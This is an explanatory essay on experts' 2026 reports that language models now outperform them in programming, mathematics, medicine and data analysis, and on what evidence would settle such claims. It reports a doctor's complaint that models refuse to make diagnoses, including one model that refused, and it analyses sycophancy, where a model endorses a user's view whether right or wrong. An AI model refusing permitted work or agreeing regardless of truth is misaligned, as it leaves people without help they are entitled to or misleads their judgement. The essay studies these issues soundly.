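# Expert reports that language models have become their superiors, and how to test them

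## What does it mean to say that a model is an expert's superior?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. When such programs came into general use at the end of 2022, a professional who tried one, such as a physician or programmer, normally gave it instructions, read the result and corrected it. Some practitioners now say that they ask the model what to do and follow its advice, and that when they disagree with it, they often find that the mistake was theirs. Such accounts multiplied in 2026. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), made this claim in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* about small blocks of code, graphics chip programs and building a server. An *expert report*, such as his, is a practitioner's first-hand statement about how a model's ability in their field compares with their own.

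The reports concern *frontier language models*, the most capable general text-producing AI systems available at a given date, so the group changes from month to month. Developers train such a model on vast quantities of text, and it learns the statistical patterns of language. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains that the model then writes an answer one word at a time by predicting what should come next. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps and check those steps before they answer.

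A user consults a model by asking a question in ordinary language. They can attach a laboratory report, a spreadsheet or a folder of code, then object to the answer or add a fact, and the model can still draw on the earlier exchange. Many systems also let the model search the literature, or write and run a short program and use the output. The software that supplies these tools, along with memory and standing instructions, is called the *harness*. Experts who praise a model have nearly always used it inside a harness, and the same model might have given a worse answer without the search tool or the uploaded file.

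### Five claims in one phrase

"Better than me" can mean at least five things. The model may recall more facts, rules and sources. It may answer the typical case correctly more often. It may show better judgement about which question to ask or which method to use. It may be faster or cheaper at equal quality. Or it may take the initiative, so that the expert ends up responding to its proposals. People conflate these claims because all five can appear true in one good conversation, but some can easily be true without the others.

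In KevinMD's podcast interview *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the case of an 82-year-old patient with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The patient bled from the gut three years ago, weighs 243 pounds and has a creatinine of 1.7, a blood value that points to weakened kidneys. The physician wants the right dose of apixaban, a drug that helps prevent another clot but makes another bleed more likely. Wachter said he could not put all these details to a conventional reference work, whereas a language model takes the whole description and gives an answer similar to a colleague's.

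The model may recall more than the physician and still give worse advice. For example, it might cite trials and guideline passages that the physician has never read, then take its dose from a rule for a different disease. The model may also be more accurate on typical cases without recalling more. A lung specialist who knows the literature better than the model may overlook the kidney value late in a shift, and over a few hundred ordinary clots the model may be right more often because it misses fewer of the facts in each case.

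A model needs judgement when the physician has asked the wrong question. In this case, the deciding fact may be what caused the old bleed and whether anyone treated it. A model that advises finding that out first has given the most useful answer in the consultation, even if it recalls little about the drug and later gets the dose wrong. The choice of question can also matter before anyone consults the model. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), the Yale neurologist Lee Schwamm described a patient who woke up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. "Dizzy" may mean close to fainting or that the room is spinning, and a "dead" arm may be numb or weak. Somebody has to establish which, and a person has already done so by the time a physician types "weakness of the left arm" into a chat window.

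A model can be faster than an expert without giving better answers. If it produces in ten seconds the dose that a physician would have reached after twenty minutes with reference works, it is faster, but the other four claims may all be false. Wachter's wording comes closest to the claim of speed, since an answer like a colleague's is equal in quality but available when no colleague may be free.

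Initiative is an unreliable sign of superiority. If the physician asks only about the dose and the model also asks about the patient's other medicines, because some painkillers promote bleeding, the exchange feels like talking to a senior colleague. But a model can volunteer six warnings that don't matter, and one that volunteers nothing can still name the best next question when a physician asks for it. Initiative also depends partly on settings, so users may be impressed by behaviour they switched on themselves. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said in Scientific American that telling a chatbot to take on the persona of a doctor may lead it to collect data as a physician would.

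The same five claims are also distinct outside medicine. For example, an analyst uploads two files to a language model. One holds a program's answers to all 3,000 questions of a reading test, and the other holds human volunteers' answers to 100 of those questions. The program got 92% right and the volunteers 90%. The analyst asks whether the program's lead is statistically significant, and the model writes code, runs it and returns a number.

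A model could list a dozen significance tests from memory, more than the analyst has heard of, and pick an unsuitable one. It could also run the requested test without error, and do so more reliably than the analyst over a year of similar requests, but miss that the request is flawed because the two percentages come from different sets of questions. The 100 questions the volunteers answered may be easier or harder than the other 2,900, and there are few of them. If the volunteers' true rate is 90%, the standard error of their score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points, which is more than the whole lead. Better judgement here means using only the 100 shared questions and counting those on which exactly one side was right. A model could propose this comparison and still make mistakes in the code.

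Analysts do make this mistake. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) pointed it out in SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tests. On almost every task, people had answered a small sample of the items, while the systems had answered all of them.

If the model takes a minute to write the same script the analyst would have written in an hour, it is only faster. If it opens the answer key without being asked and flags forty suspicious entries, it has taken the initiative, but someone still has to check whether they are errors.

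### Better than whom?

Each of these claims also needs a *comparator*: the people evaluators measure the model against, and the conditions those people work under. In an expert's report, the comparator is one person, the expert. If that expert is at the 30th percentile of their profession on a task, a model at the 35th is better than they are but worse than most of their colleagues. Even a strong practitioner can rank low on a task outside their specialty, as when a cardiologist assesses a photograph of a rash or a statistician writes a web server.

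The claim that a model is "better than the average practitioner" compares it with a whole profession, so it depends on who counts as a member. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale on which "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Expert" at least the 90th. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without such a rule, the percentages can mislead. A chief executive estimated in Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat* (2026) that, nineteen times out of twenty, AI is smarter than 95% of people on almost any topic. If the comparison is with all adults, most of whom have never studied most topics, the estimate could be exactly right even if every specialist still outperformed the model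 in their own specialty.

When a model is compared with people, their working conditions matter as much as their rank. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, one of the best players alive at the time. On one of the SuperGLUE tasks, as Declerck and colleagues note, models were compared with a pool of online workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Commentators have called victories over both "superhuman".

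The most demanding ordinary comparison is with the best team and its instruments. In a hospital, that means several specialists with a laboratory, scanners, reference works and the patient in the room. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go much further. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that, at the least, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human level would otherwise keep changing. Tools affect ordinary comparisons too. An expert with a search engine is harder to outperform than the same expert without one, and if the team may also consult the model, the comparison tests whether the people add anything to it.

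A report at the first of these three levels cannot substitute for evidence at the other two. A radiologist who says "it is better than I am at this" may be right, but that tells the hospital little about whether to replace its weekly case conference.

### What would settle each claim

Any test of accuracy needs a *ground truth*, an answer that evaluators fix independently of both the model and the expert and use to score their judgements. A biopsy can supply one, and so can the later course of a disease. In programming, evaluators often use hidden tests. Hotz, for example, gave several models the same course assignment and counted the hidden tests their code failed. The expert's own opinion cannot be the ground truth, because a model scored against it can at best match the expert. The abstract of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, reproduced in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024),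 makes the general point that treating human labels as the truth assumes humans are superior to any model trained on those labels.

Some questions have no single right answer. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, a physician who studies clinical decisions distinguishes diagnosis from management, which means choosing what to do next. In management, a doctor usually has several reasonable options. The physician's colleagues might treat two 68-year-old men with early prostate cancer differently, and both treatments could be right. Evaluators then have to rely on patients' outcomes or on a panel's agreement about which options are acceptable, and a result based on a panel is only as reliable as the panel's judgment.

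The claim that a model recalls more facts than an expert is the easiest to test. Both answer questions with documented answers, and the evaluators count invented facts as well as correct ones. A lead for the model would be unsurprising because, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out, developers train these systems on far more data than any person ever sees. A second round in which the experts may consult their reference works would show how much of the lead remains under normal working conditions.

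To compare accuracy on typical cases, evaluators need a representative sample of cases from practice, and the model and the expert must each answer before seeing the other's answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare systems. If people have to judge the answers, evaluators should use a *blinded comparison*, in which the judges do not know which answers came from a model and which from a person. Evaluators should also report easy and hard cases separately, because a model could do better than experts on ordinary cases but much worse on hard ones, and a single average would hide the difference. Science-Based Medicine cites a rule of thumb, not meant literally, that 5% of medical knowledge is enough to handle 95% of cases and the remaining 95% of knowledge is needed for the rest. On that account, expertise lies in managing the hard 5% of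 cases.

A written case is a poor test of judgement when its author has already chosen the relevant facts. The evaluator should instead release each fact only on request, and score both what each side asked for and the conclusion it reached. An equivalent test of data analysis would give each side a vague question and a raw file in which the evaluator has planted a flaw, such as the mismatched samples above.

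A test of whether a model is faster or cheaper than an expert should compare the time and money each needs to reach the same quality, and the model's time should include the time the expert spends checking its output. Hotz reported that the server the models built performed better than anything he could deliver, "at least with any sort of time control", which leaves open what he could have built with no deadline.

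The evidence for initiative comes from the transcript, where someone marks who first raised each step and then, separately, whether the step helped. The harness and standing instructions have to be the same in every run, or the count may reflect the prompt rather than the model's initiative.

An expert in the middle of a consultation has none of this apparatus and has to judge the answers as they appear on the screen. Fluency and sycophancy can both distort that judgment. *Fluency* is the ease, order and confidence with which an answer is expressed, whether or not it is correct. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, whether or not it is right, so a physician who mentions the dose they have in mind learns very little when the model repeats it. Good *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that prove correct,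 would help. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives as 90% certain are right. A model can be more accurate than the expert and still be poorly calibrated, in which case the expert can't use its stated confidence to decide when to overrule it.

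## What have experts reported, and on what evidence?

A few of the experts who published reports in 2026 had an outside check on the model's answers. The programmer George Hotz had a course assignment with hidden tests, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers could ask the person whose method the model had extended. Most of the others had only their own judgement, and several found the models still fall well short of people in their field.

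### Programming

Hotz, writing as geohot on 30 November 2026, said Astra 6.2 was the first model that often writes a better small block of code than he would. He said Gemini Neon was the first to outdo him at GPU kernels, the short programs that run on a graphics chip and that programmers tune for speed. For the server, he had Fable 5.2 direct several copies of Opus.

His claim is about skill with small blocks, which he calls "micro", a video game term for controlling individual units as opposed to strategy. He doesn't say that Astra is better than he is at deciding what to build or at dividing a large program into parts.

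The assignment with hidden tests came from the first week of a course. Only Astra passed every test, and its code was a third as long as the code from Kimi, Opus or GLM. This is the only part of Hotz's report scored by someone else's tests, but it only compares the models with each other. Hotz doesn't mention doing the assignment himself, and an experienced programmer would presumably pass a first-week exercise too.

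The kernels and the server would be easy to check, because timing two programs shows which is faster. Hotz links to the kernels that Gemini was writing for tinygrad, his machine-learning software, but gives no timings comparing them with his own code. The models that built the server could also benchmark it repeatedly and keep improving it, whereas in a conversation a model often gets one attempt and no such measurement.

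Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 were current, Hotz thought that progress from the existing training methods would level off, because mediocre data would produce mediocre models. He now calls that view "dumb". The reversal adds some weight to his report, because he was not confirming what he already thought. However, his doubts were more about when machines would surpass him than whether they would. He writes that he learned at 15 that they would surpass him at everything, and he named his blog "the singularity is nearer".

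### Mathematics

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) is a minute-by-minute account of one piece of work. Gowers won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. He took his questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson on sums of whole numbers.

When the numbers in a set are added in pairs, including each number with itself, {0, 1, 2} gives five different totals and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of k whole numbers can give any count of totals from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1, which is more than a billion for k = 30, are enough to produce every possible count, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

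After 17 minutes, the model returned a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k², the best possible rate. Nathanson's argument in effect uses powers of 2, because no two pairs of them have the same total. The model replaced them with a known kind of set that has the same property but is more compact. Gowers checked the model's argument himself.

The harder version of the question adds h numbers at a time instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, already had a method for it, but the numbers in his sets grew exponentially with k. The model first made a partial improvement, which Rajagopal called routine. It then reduced the growth to a fixed power of k for each h. Rajagopal needed coincidences such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, so his sets contain series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. A long series soon reaches very large numbers. The model replaced the series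 with separate pairs, each containing a number u and 4u. Every pair supplies one such coincidence, and because no pair builds on another, the numbers stay much smaller.

Rajagopal read the proof and judged it almost certainly correct, both line by line and at the level of ideas. He called the central idea original and clever, and said he would be proud to have found it after a week or two, whereas the model found it in less than an hour. Few people could have checked the proof better, since it extends his own work. Gowers does not report any journal review or formal computer check.

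Gowers stresses that he contributed no mathematics, but Rajagopal did contribute some. Rajagopal writes that he asked the model, through Gowers, whether more compact sets could replace his series, so he had already identified the obstacle. The model found something that Rajagopal had no idea how to construct, but he had helped it choose what to look for.

Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He wouldn't call it amazing, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. He is therefore comparing the model with a doctoral student, and he doesn't claim that it is a better mathematician than he is. In his own recent collaborations, models had made useful contributions but had not produced game-changing ideas. He also didn't know how far the result carries over to branches where mathematicians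 start from a set of ideas and see where they lead.

Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One of them concerns how many points you can join with lines in k colours before a triangle of a single colour becomes unavoidable. Gowers had once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. He called the ten results extraordinarily impressive, but argued that models were not yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have produced a flood of results.

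*Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'* (Bumiller, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 350 findings in nearly every subfield of mathematics on 6 October. These results don't prove that a model is better at every aspect of the subject, but people can no longer cite a lack of such results as evidence that it isn't.

Another of Gowers's reasons came from his own use of ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. The approaches it suggested to open problems often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which encouraged him until it had happened five times with no obvious progress. He concluded that models do not yet have a mathematician's "nose" for which approaches are worth pursuing, and that they may compensate with wide knowledge and a very large number of attempts. He would change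 his mind if a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying. He thinks models may well reach that level within a year or two.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has changed his assessment over a longer period. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that in 2024 he likened using a chatbot to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". That remark is not evidence about current models. In March 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI made his papers richer and broader, with more graphics and code and deeper literature research. But he still did the core of his mathematics with pen and paper, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reported.

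By the autumn, Tao no longer questioned whether models could solve hard problems. On 11 September he published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), in which he and 24 other Fields medallists wrote that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. He told Bumiller that he had become numb to events that would have been jaw-dropping a year earlier.

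Most of what Tao said in these months concerns AI's effect on mathematics. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced a solution the same month. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he argued that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was harming the long-term health of mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Tao doesn't compare himself with a model in any of these statements. He accepts that models solve problems and asks what else mathematicians do that is worth protecting.

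Other mathematicians disagree about how much originality the Navier–Stokes result required. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Steven Strogatz of Cornell said that AI systems could easily solve the research questions he and his colleagues find interesting. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern expressed awe at the feat but pointed out that the system had followed an approach other mathematicians had been developing for many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford still saw none of the leaps of creativity that produce new mathematics.

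Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, reports a much smaller benefit. In *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026), he estimated in August that models speed up his research by no more than about 15%. They save him time on code, diagrams and literature searches, but those tasks were never a large part of his work. He finds models good at catching simple mistakes, poor at explaining papers and not particularly useful on the problems he cares about.

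One of Pixton's examples shows how a model can waste an expert's time. He asked for a proof by a route he suggested, and the model returned one in four steps. The first step contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable intermediate claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

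Pixton estimated the 15% rather than measuring it, and he doesn't say which models he used. His kind of work may explain much of the difference from Gowers's experience in May. Pixton often looks for "a good formula", so part of the problem is deciding what would count as an answer, whereas Gowers gave the model a question with a definite target.

Pixton is not an isolated case. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July 2026. A fair number said that AI had helped their research in limited ways, and they seemed to expect it to keep complementing people. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, was confident that AI would "very shortly" become superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. He is a well-placed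 expert, but this is a forecast, and it implies that he didn't think the models of July had reached that level.

### Medicine

Tangent's *A Plea to the Labs*, published on 10 June 2026, is an anonymous hospital doctor's protest against models that refuse to make diagnoses. The doctor thinks it quite likely that every leading model would make fewer diagnostic mistakes than the average physician, and describes two cases.

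One is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved it consistently, but only in harnesses that let them zoom in on the recording, and only when the doctor included the patient's history. One of the hospital's most senior cardiologists did better, solving it from the recording alone.

The other case is a smartphone photograph of a blood smear, taken through a microscope. GPT-5.2 consistently mistook acute myeloid leukaemia for the chronic form, a dangerous error, while Gemini and Claude got it right. By June, all the leading models that would answer listed three possible diagnoses. The doctor calls these lists very reasonable, though that is an easier standard to meet than ranking the right disease first.

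Both cases were hard puzzles that the doctor used to find the models' limits, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on ordinary patients. The doctor also doesn't explain what confirmed each diagnosis. The newest model, Fable 5, refused to diagnose. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two of the models the essay praises, also fact-checked it. The doctor concedes that models don't outperform an entire hospital system, which is the comparison that matters most to a patient.

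Better-known physicians have described general impressions. Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, told The New York Times in February that AI programs were becoming "existentially threatening" for doctors. He rehearses difficult conversations with a chatbot, such as whether to insert a feeding tube in a dying patient, and is uncomfortable with how good it is at finding ways to talk to patients. He said that he and many of his colleagues have to ask when doctors should get out of the way. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, said without qualification that AI already outpaces physicians in reasoning and diagnosis. Neither man named a model or described a case where someone had compared its answer with a doctor's. Chen has not worked with AI companies, but Krumholz advises OpenEvidence, which makes an AI program for doctors, and co-founded two AI start-ups.

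In an April interview on KevinMD about his new book on AI in health care, Robert Wachter compared OpenEvidence with a colleague. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and guidelines before it answers. Wachter was less certain that it can tell a good study from a bad one, as an expert who writes a chapter in a reference work can. He said that AI has no empathy but can "fake empathy like the best doctor". He described no check on any of OpenEvidence's answers.

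In *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos describes his own experience as a heart patient. A monitor had recorded repeated runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. His cardiologists offered a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or medication without making clear which was right for him, and one told him that he was in an "evidence-free zone". He then asked ChatGPT to describe his outlook, first as an optimist would and then as a pessimist would. He found both versions clear, careful and honest, and concluded that the model had been more helpful than the doctors.

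By "helpful" he meant that ChatGPT helped him understand his situation. He gives his doctors full credit for stopping the abnormal heart rhythm, which they did by destroying some scar tissue from an old heart attack. Cardiology is not his specialty, so he was better placed to judge whether an explanation was clear than whether its survival odds were right. He doesn't name the version of ChatGPT or mention any cardiologist reviewing its answers. The post is undated, but he wrote it after JAMA published his paper on the same theme in March 2026.

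Other physicians think these reports leave out most of their work. Lee Schwamm, the Yale neurologist, told The New York Times that a chatbot can only reason from the data someone gives it and cannot get that information out of the patient. He accepts that AI can outperform doctors at reading an ECG, where it finds patterns that cardiologists can't see. Joshua Steinberg, a primary care physician in New York State, said that even if an AI had read all the medical literature, he would still be the expert on his patients. Jeffrey Linder of Northwestern pointed out that an internist gets to know patients' values and families over time. This knowledge directly affects treatment, because two patients with the same disease may want different things.

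Adam Rodman dissents, although he co-wrote a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians on several written reasoning tasks. He told Narang in an interview on 15 June 2026, reported in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are very good at integrating information that a physician has already gathered and selected. They can also take a patient's history by conversation. He considers them not at all good at the rest, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice or phoning other people to find out what happened. Jasmeen Pombra, a hospital physician at Kaiser Permanente, made a similar point about the overall clinical impression that doctors form from subtle signs after years of practice.

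These physicians offer no more measurements than Chen or Wachter do. None of them describes a trial in which a patient was harmed because a model lacked the bedside information. Much of what they say is compatible with the favourable reports, since a model could be better at naming a disease from a complete case file but unable to compile the file. The main disagreement is about how much that inability matters. Tangent holds that the only thing that counts in medicine is reaching the correct diagnosis or, failing that, taking the right steps towards it. Rodman considers the examination and the detective work just as important as the reasoning that follows, and people still do most of those steps.

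### Data analysis

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a detailed first-hand account of data work in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He had early access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and gave it a problem from his own research. Researchers often ask people to rate messy material, such as how innovative an idea is, and want to know when they can trust an AI's ratings instead. Fable wrote a 19-page design, then worked for nine and a half hours and delivered a program that calibrates human and AI ratings against each other and analyses the results.

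Mollick noticed several errors and omissions, some of which came from the design he had asked for, and told the model to correct them. When he wrote about the program, he had spent only an hour with it and expected that it still contained bugs. He had also asked Fable for a map of travel times based on real data, and found that it had filled in remote places such as Greenland with estimates.

He also had Fable write a social science paper, which he called the most sophisticated he had seen from an AI. A reader who commented below the newsletter had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro review the paper. The review recommended major revision, mainly because the paper's strongest claims were not the ones registered in advance. The commenter, who had not read the whole paper, thought authors normally fix such flaws during review. A statistician might take the registration problem more seriously, because researchers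 register their claims in advance so that they can't choose them after seeing the data.

Mollick reports that the model, Fable, now takes the initiative. It made hundreds of small choices without consulting him, and he compares himself to a patron who commissions a work and judges the result. But he doesn't claim that Fable understands data analysis better than he does, and he caught its mistakes himself. This is also only one account, from a researcher who uses statistics but isn't a statistician.

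Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent, a system that writes and runs analysis code on its own, more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39% among economists and 4% in education research. Among those who used AI, the most common use was writing analysis code, followed by editing prose, then getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only seeking advice and background resembles consulting a superior, and the survey did not measure whether the advice was better than the researcher's own judgement.

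Users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than colleagues in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Anthropic found no evidence that users submitted more papers to journals, and it cautions that early adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic sells one of these agents and recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid accounts, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Even in this sample, only 20% of researchers regularly handed analysis to an agent in early 2026.

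### How strong is the basis, and which reports get published?

The table sorts the reports by what supports them. An expert who appears twice made claims of different strength.

| Basis | Report | Model | What the expert concluded | Check on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently checked result | Gowers, May 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The model produced work at the level of a PhD chapter | Rajagopal, whose method it extends, read the proof |
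| Independently checked result | geohot, November 2026, course assignment | Astra 6.2 | It did better than the other models | Hidden tests, with no human comparator |
| Comparison with the expert's own or a colleague's work | geohot, November 2026, code, kernels and server | Astra 6.2, Gemini Neon, Fable 5.2 with Opus | The models do better than he does | His own judgement, without published timings |
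| Comparison with the expert's own or a colleague's work | Tangent, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and others | Models probably make fewer errors than the average physician | Two puzzle cases, one of which a cardiologist solved with less information |
| Comparison with the expert's own or a colleague's work | One Useful Thing, on the release of Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | The model did the work and he judged it | Mollick corrected errors in an hour's review |
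| Comparison with the expert's own or a colleague's work | Gowers, August 2026 | ChatGPT 5.6 Pro | It lacks a sense of which approaches are promising | His own judgement |
| Comparison with the expert's own or a colleague's work | Pixton, August 2026 | Not named | Research is at most about 15% faster | His own estimate |
| General impression | Chen and Krumholz in The New York Times, February 2026 | Not named | AI threatens or already outpaces physicians | None described |
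| General impression | Wachter on KevinMD, April 2026 | OpenEvidence | It answers much as a colleague would | None described |
| General impression | Lantos, undated | ChatGPT, version not named | It explains better than his doctors did | None described |
| General impression | Tao, September 2026 | Language models in general | They can solve major outstanding problems | Rests on published results, not on a comparison with his own work |
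| General impression | Schwamm, Steinberg and Linder in The New York Times, February 2026 | Not named | Models lack access to the patient and knowledge of the person | None described |
| General impression | Rodman and Pombra in Narang, June 2026 | Language models in general | Models can't examine or investigate | None described |

Even a well-checked report may be unrepresentative, because people publish striking successes and rarely write about failures. Pixton thinks that the famous examples in mathematics obscure a low success rate on hard problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians give a model 10,000 hard problems and it solves 100 of them, or 1%. If they publish 50 of the successes and 50 of the failures, readers may conclude that the model succeeds half the time.

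A single person's report can also be selective. Gowers tried ChatGPT on a selection of problems from a paper by Nathanson. He describes a closely related group of them but doesn't give a success rate for the whole selection. He chose the paper because it asks so many questions that some were likely to be fairly easy. Hotz lists tasks on which models beat him, but not those on which he still wins.

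Access and money affect which experts write these reports. Gowers says he was "fortunate to have been given access" to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Mollick had Fable before the public did. Krumholz has companies, Wachter has a book, and Tsimerman was about to join OpenAI. None of this makes their statements false, and people often join a company because they already believe in what it makes. But an expert who tried a model and was unimpressed has less reason to found a start-up on it or write about it.

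Selection can also favour the critics. Tangent complains that the press seeks out stories of people who came to harm after following a chatbot's advice, and that studies which find that models perform poorly often tested versions that were long out of date. Physicians who say that nothing can replace bedside care have an interest in defending their profession. Criticisms can keep circulating after the models they describe are gone, so readers cannot tell whether the author of an undated remark about "chatbots" would still make it.

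## Can an expert tell superior knowledge from fluent output in conversation?

Most of the experts who reported on models in 2026 judged them by reading their answers. This is difficult when the model may be better than the expert. A physician can usually spot an answer that is worse than their own. But when a model recommends something the physician would not have chosen, the physician can't tell at first whether it is right or wrong.

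The problem is at least as old as Plato, in one of whose dialogues Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks what evidence could justify a layperson in trusting one supposed expert over another. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. Someone who only knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it is an expert in a weaker sense. A model that accurately summarises every side of a dispute has shown only this weaker kind of expertise.

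Goldman distinguishes a specialist assessing a colleague, who can check the colleague's claims against their own opinions, from a layperson, whose opinions are not reliable enough for this. An expert who consults a model may move between these positions within one conversation. A physician can grade the model's answers to questions the physician has already settled, but on those questions the model can at best match the physician. Once the model cites a trial the physician has never read, the physician is a layperson on that point, though one who understands the vocabulary.

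### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's list consists of the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and past results.

A conversation with a model mostly supplies arguments. If the listener can judge the premises and the reasoning, the argument itself justifies the conclusion, and it doesn't matter who made it. If not, the listener may still notice that one speaker answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman accepts as a fallible sign of expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. A model can reply to almost any objection within seconds, so a physician may lose an argument with one even when the model is wrong.

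Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Similarly, developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards whatever raters like, including a confident and agreeable manner.

Agreement seems stronger, since a second opinion from another model is easy to get. Goldman shows with probabilities when it is worth nothing. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if this ratio is greater than 1:

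P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's support adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

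Sycophancy has the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician mentions the dose they have in mind and the model endorses right and wrong doses alike 90% of the time. Its endorsement is then no evidence that the dose is right. If it endorsed 90% of right doses but only 30% of wrong ones, it would be three times as likely to endorse a right dose as a wrong one, and the physician would have learned something. Two models trained on much of the same text may also repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two physicians who examined the patient separately.

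Credentials also depend on agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A hospital can learn a lot about a human candidate from a licensing exam, since people who pass have usually also spent years on wards. A model can pass the same exam without that experience, so the hospital needs separate evidence about everything the exam doesn't test.

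A source's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer's account of its own model deserves the same caution as a company-sponsored drug study.

Goldman thinks past results may be the best evidence of all. Anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can confirm it now, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will know whether it was right. Non-experts can also judge repairs and treatments by their results. An owner who can't diagnose a broken air conditioner can see that it runs again. There are so many possible repairs that someone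 who repeatedly picks the right one is probably not guessing.

For a model, the equivalent is a dated list of answers that someone scores when the biopsy or test result arrives. Conversations seldom produce such a list, and even a good list may come from a version of the model that the developer has since replaced.

### Talking like a practitioner

Since 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins has followed physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from distant collisions. He learned to discuss their work over coffee and dinner but could not do a calculation or help build a detector. He calls his ability *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a field, and distinguishes it from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work.

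*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of whether specialists could tell the difference. In the first, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers without names. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two took Collins for the physicist. Similarly, in the experiments in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), people well immersed in a group's language spoke like full practitioners.

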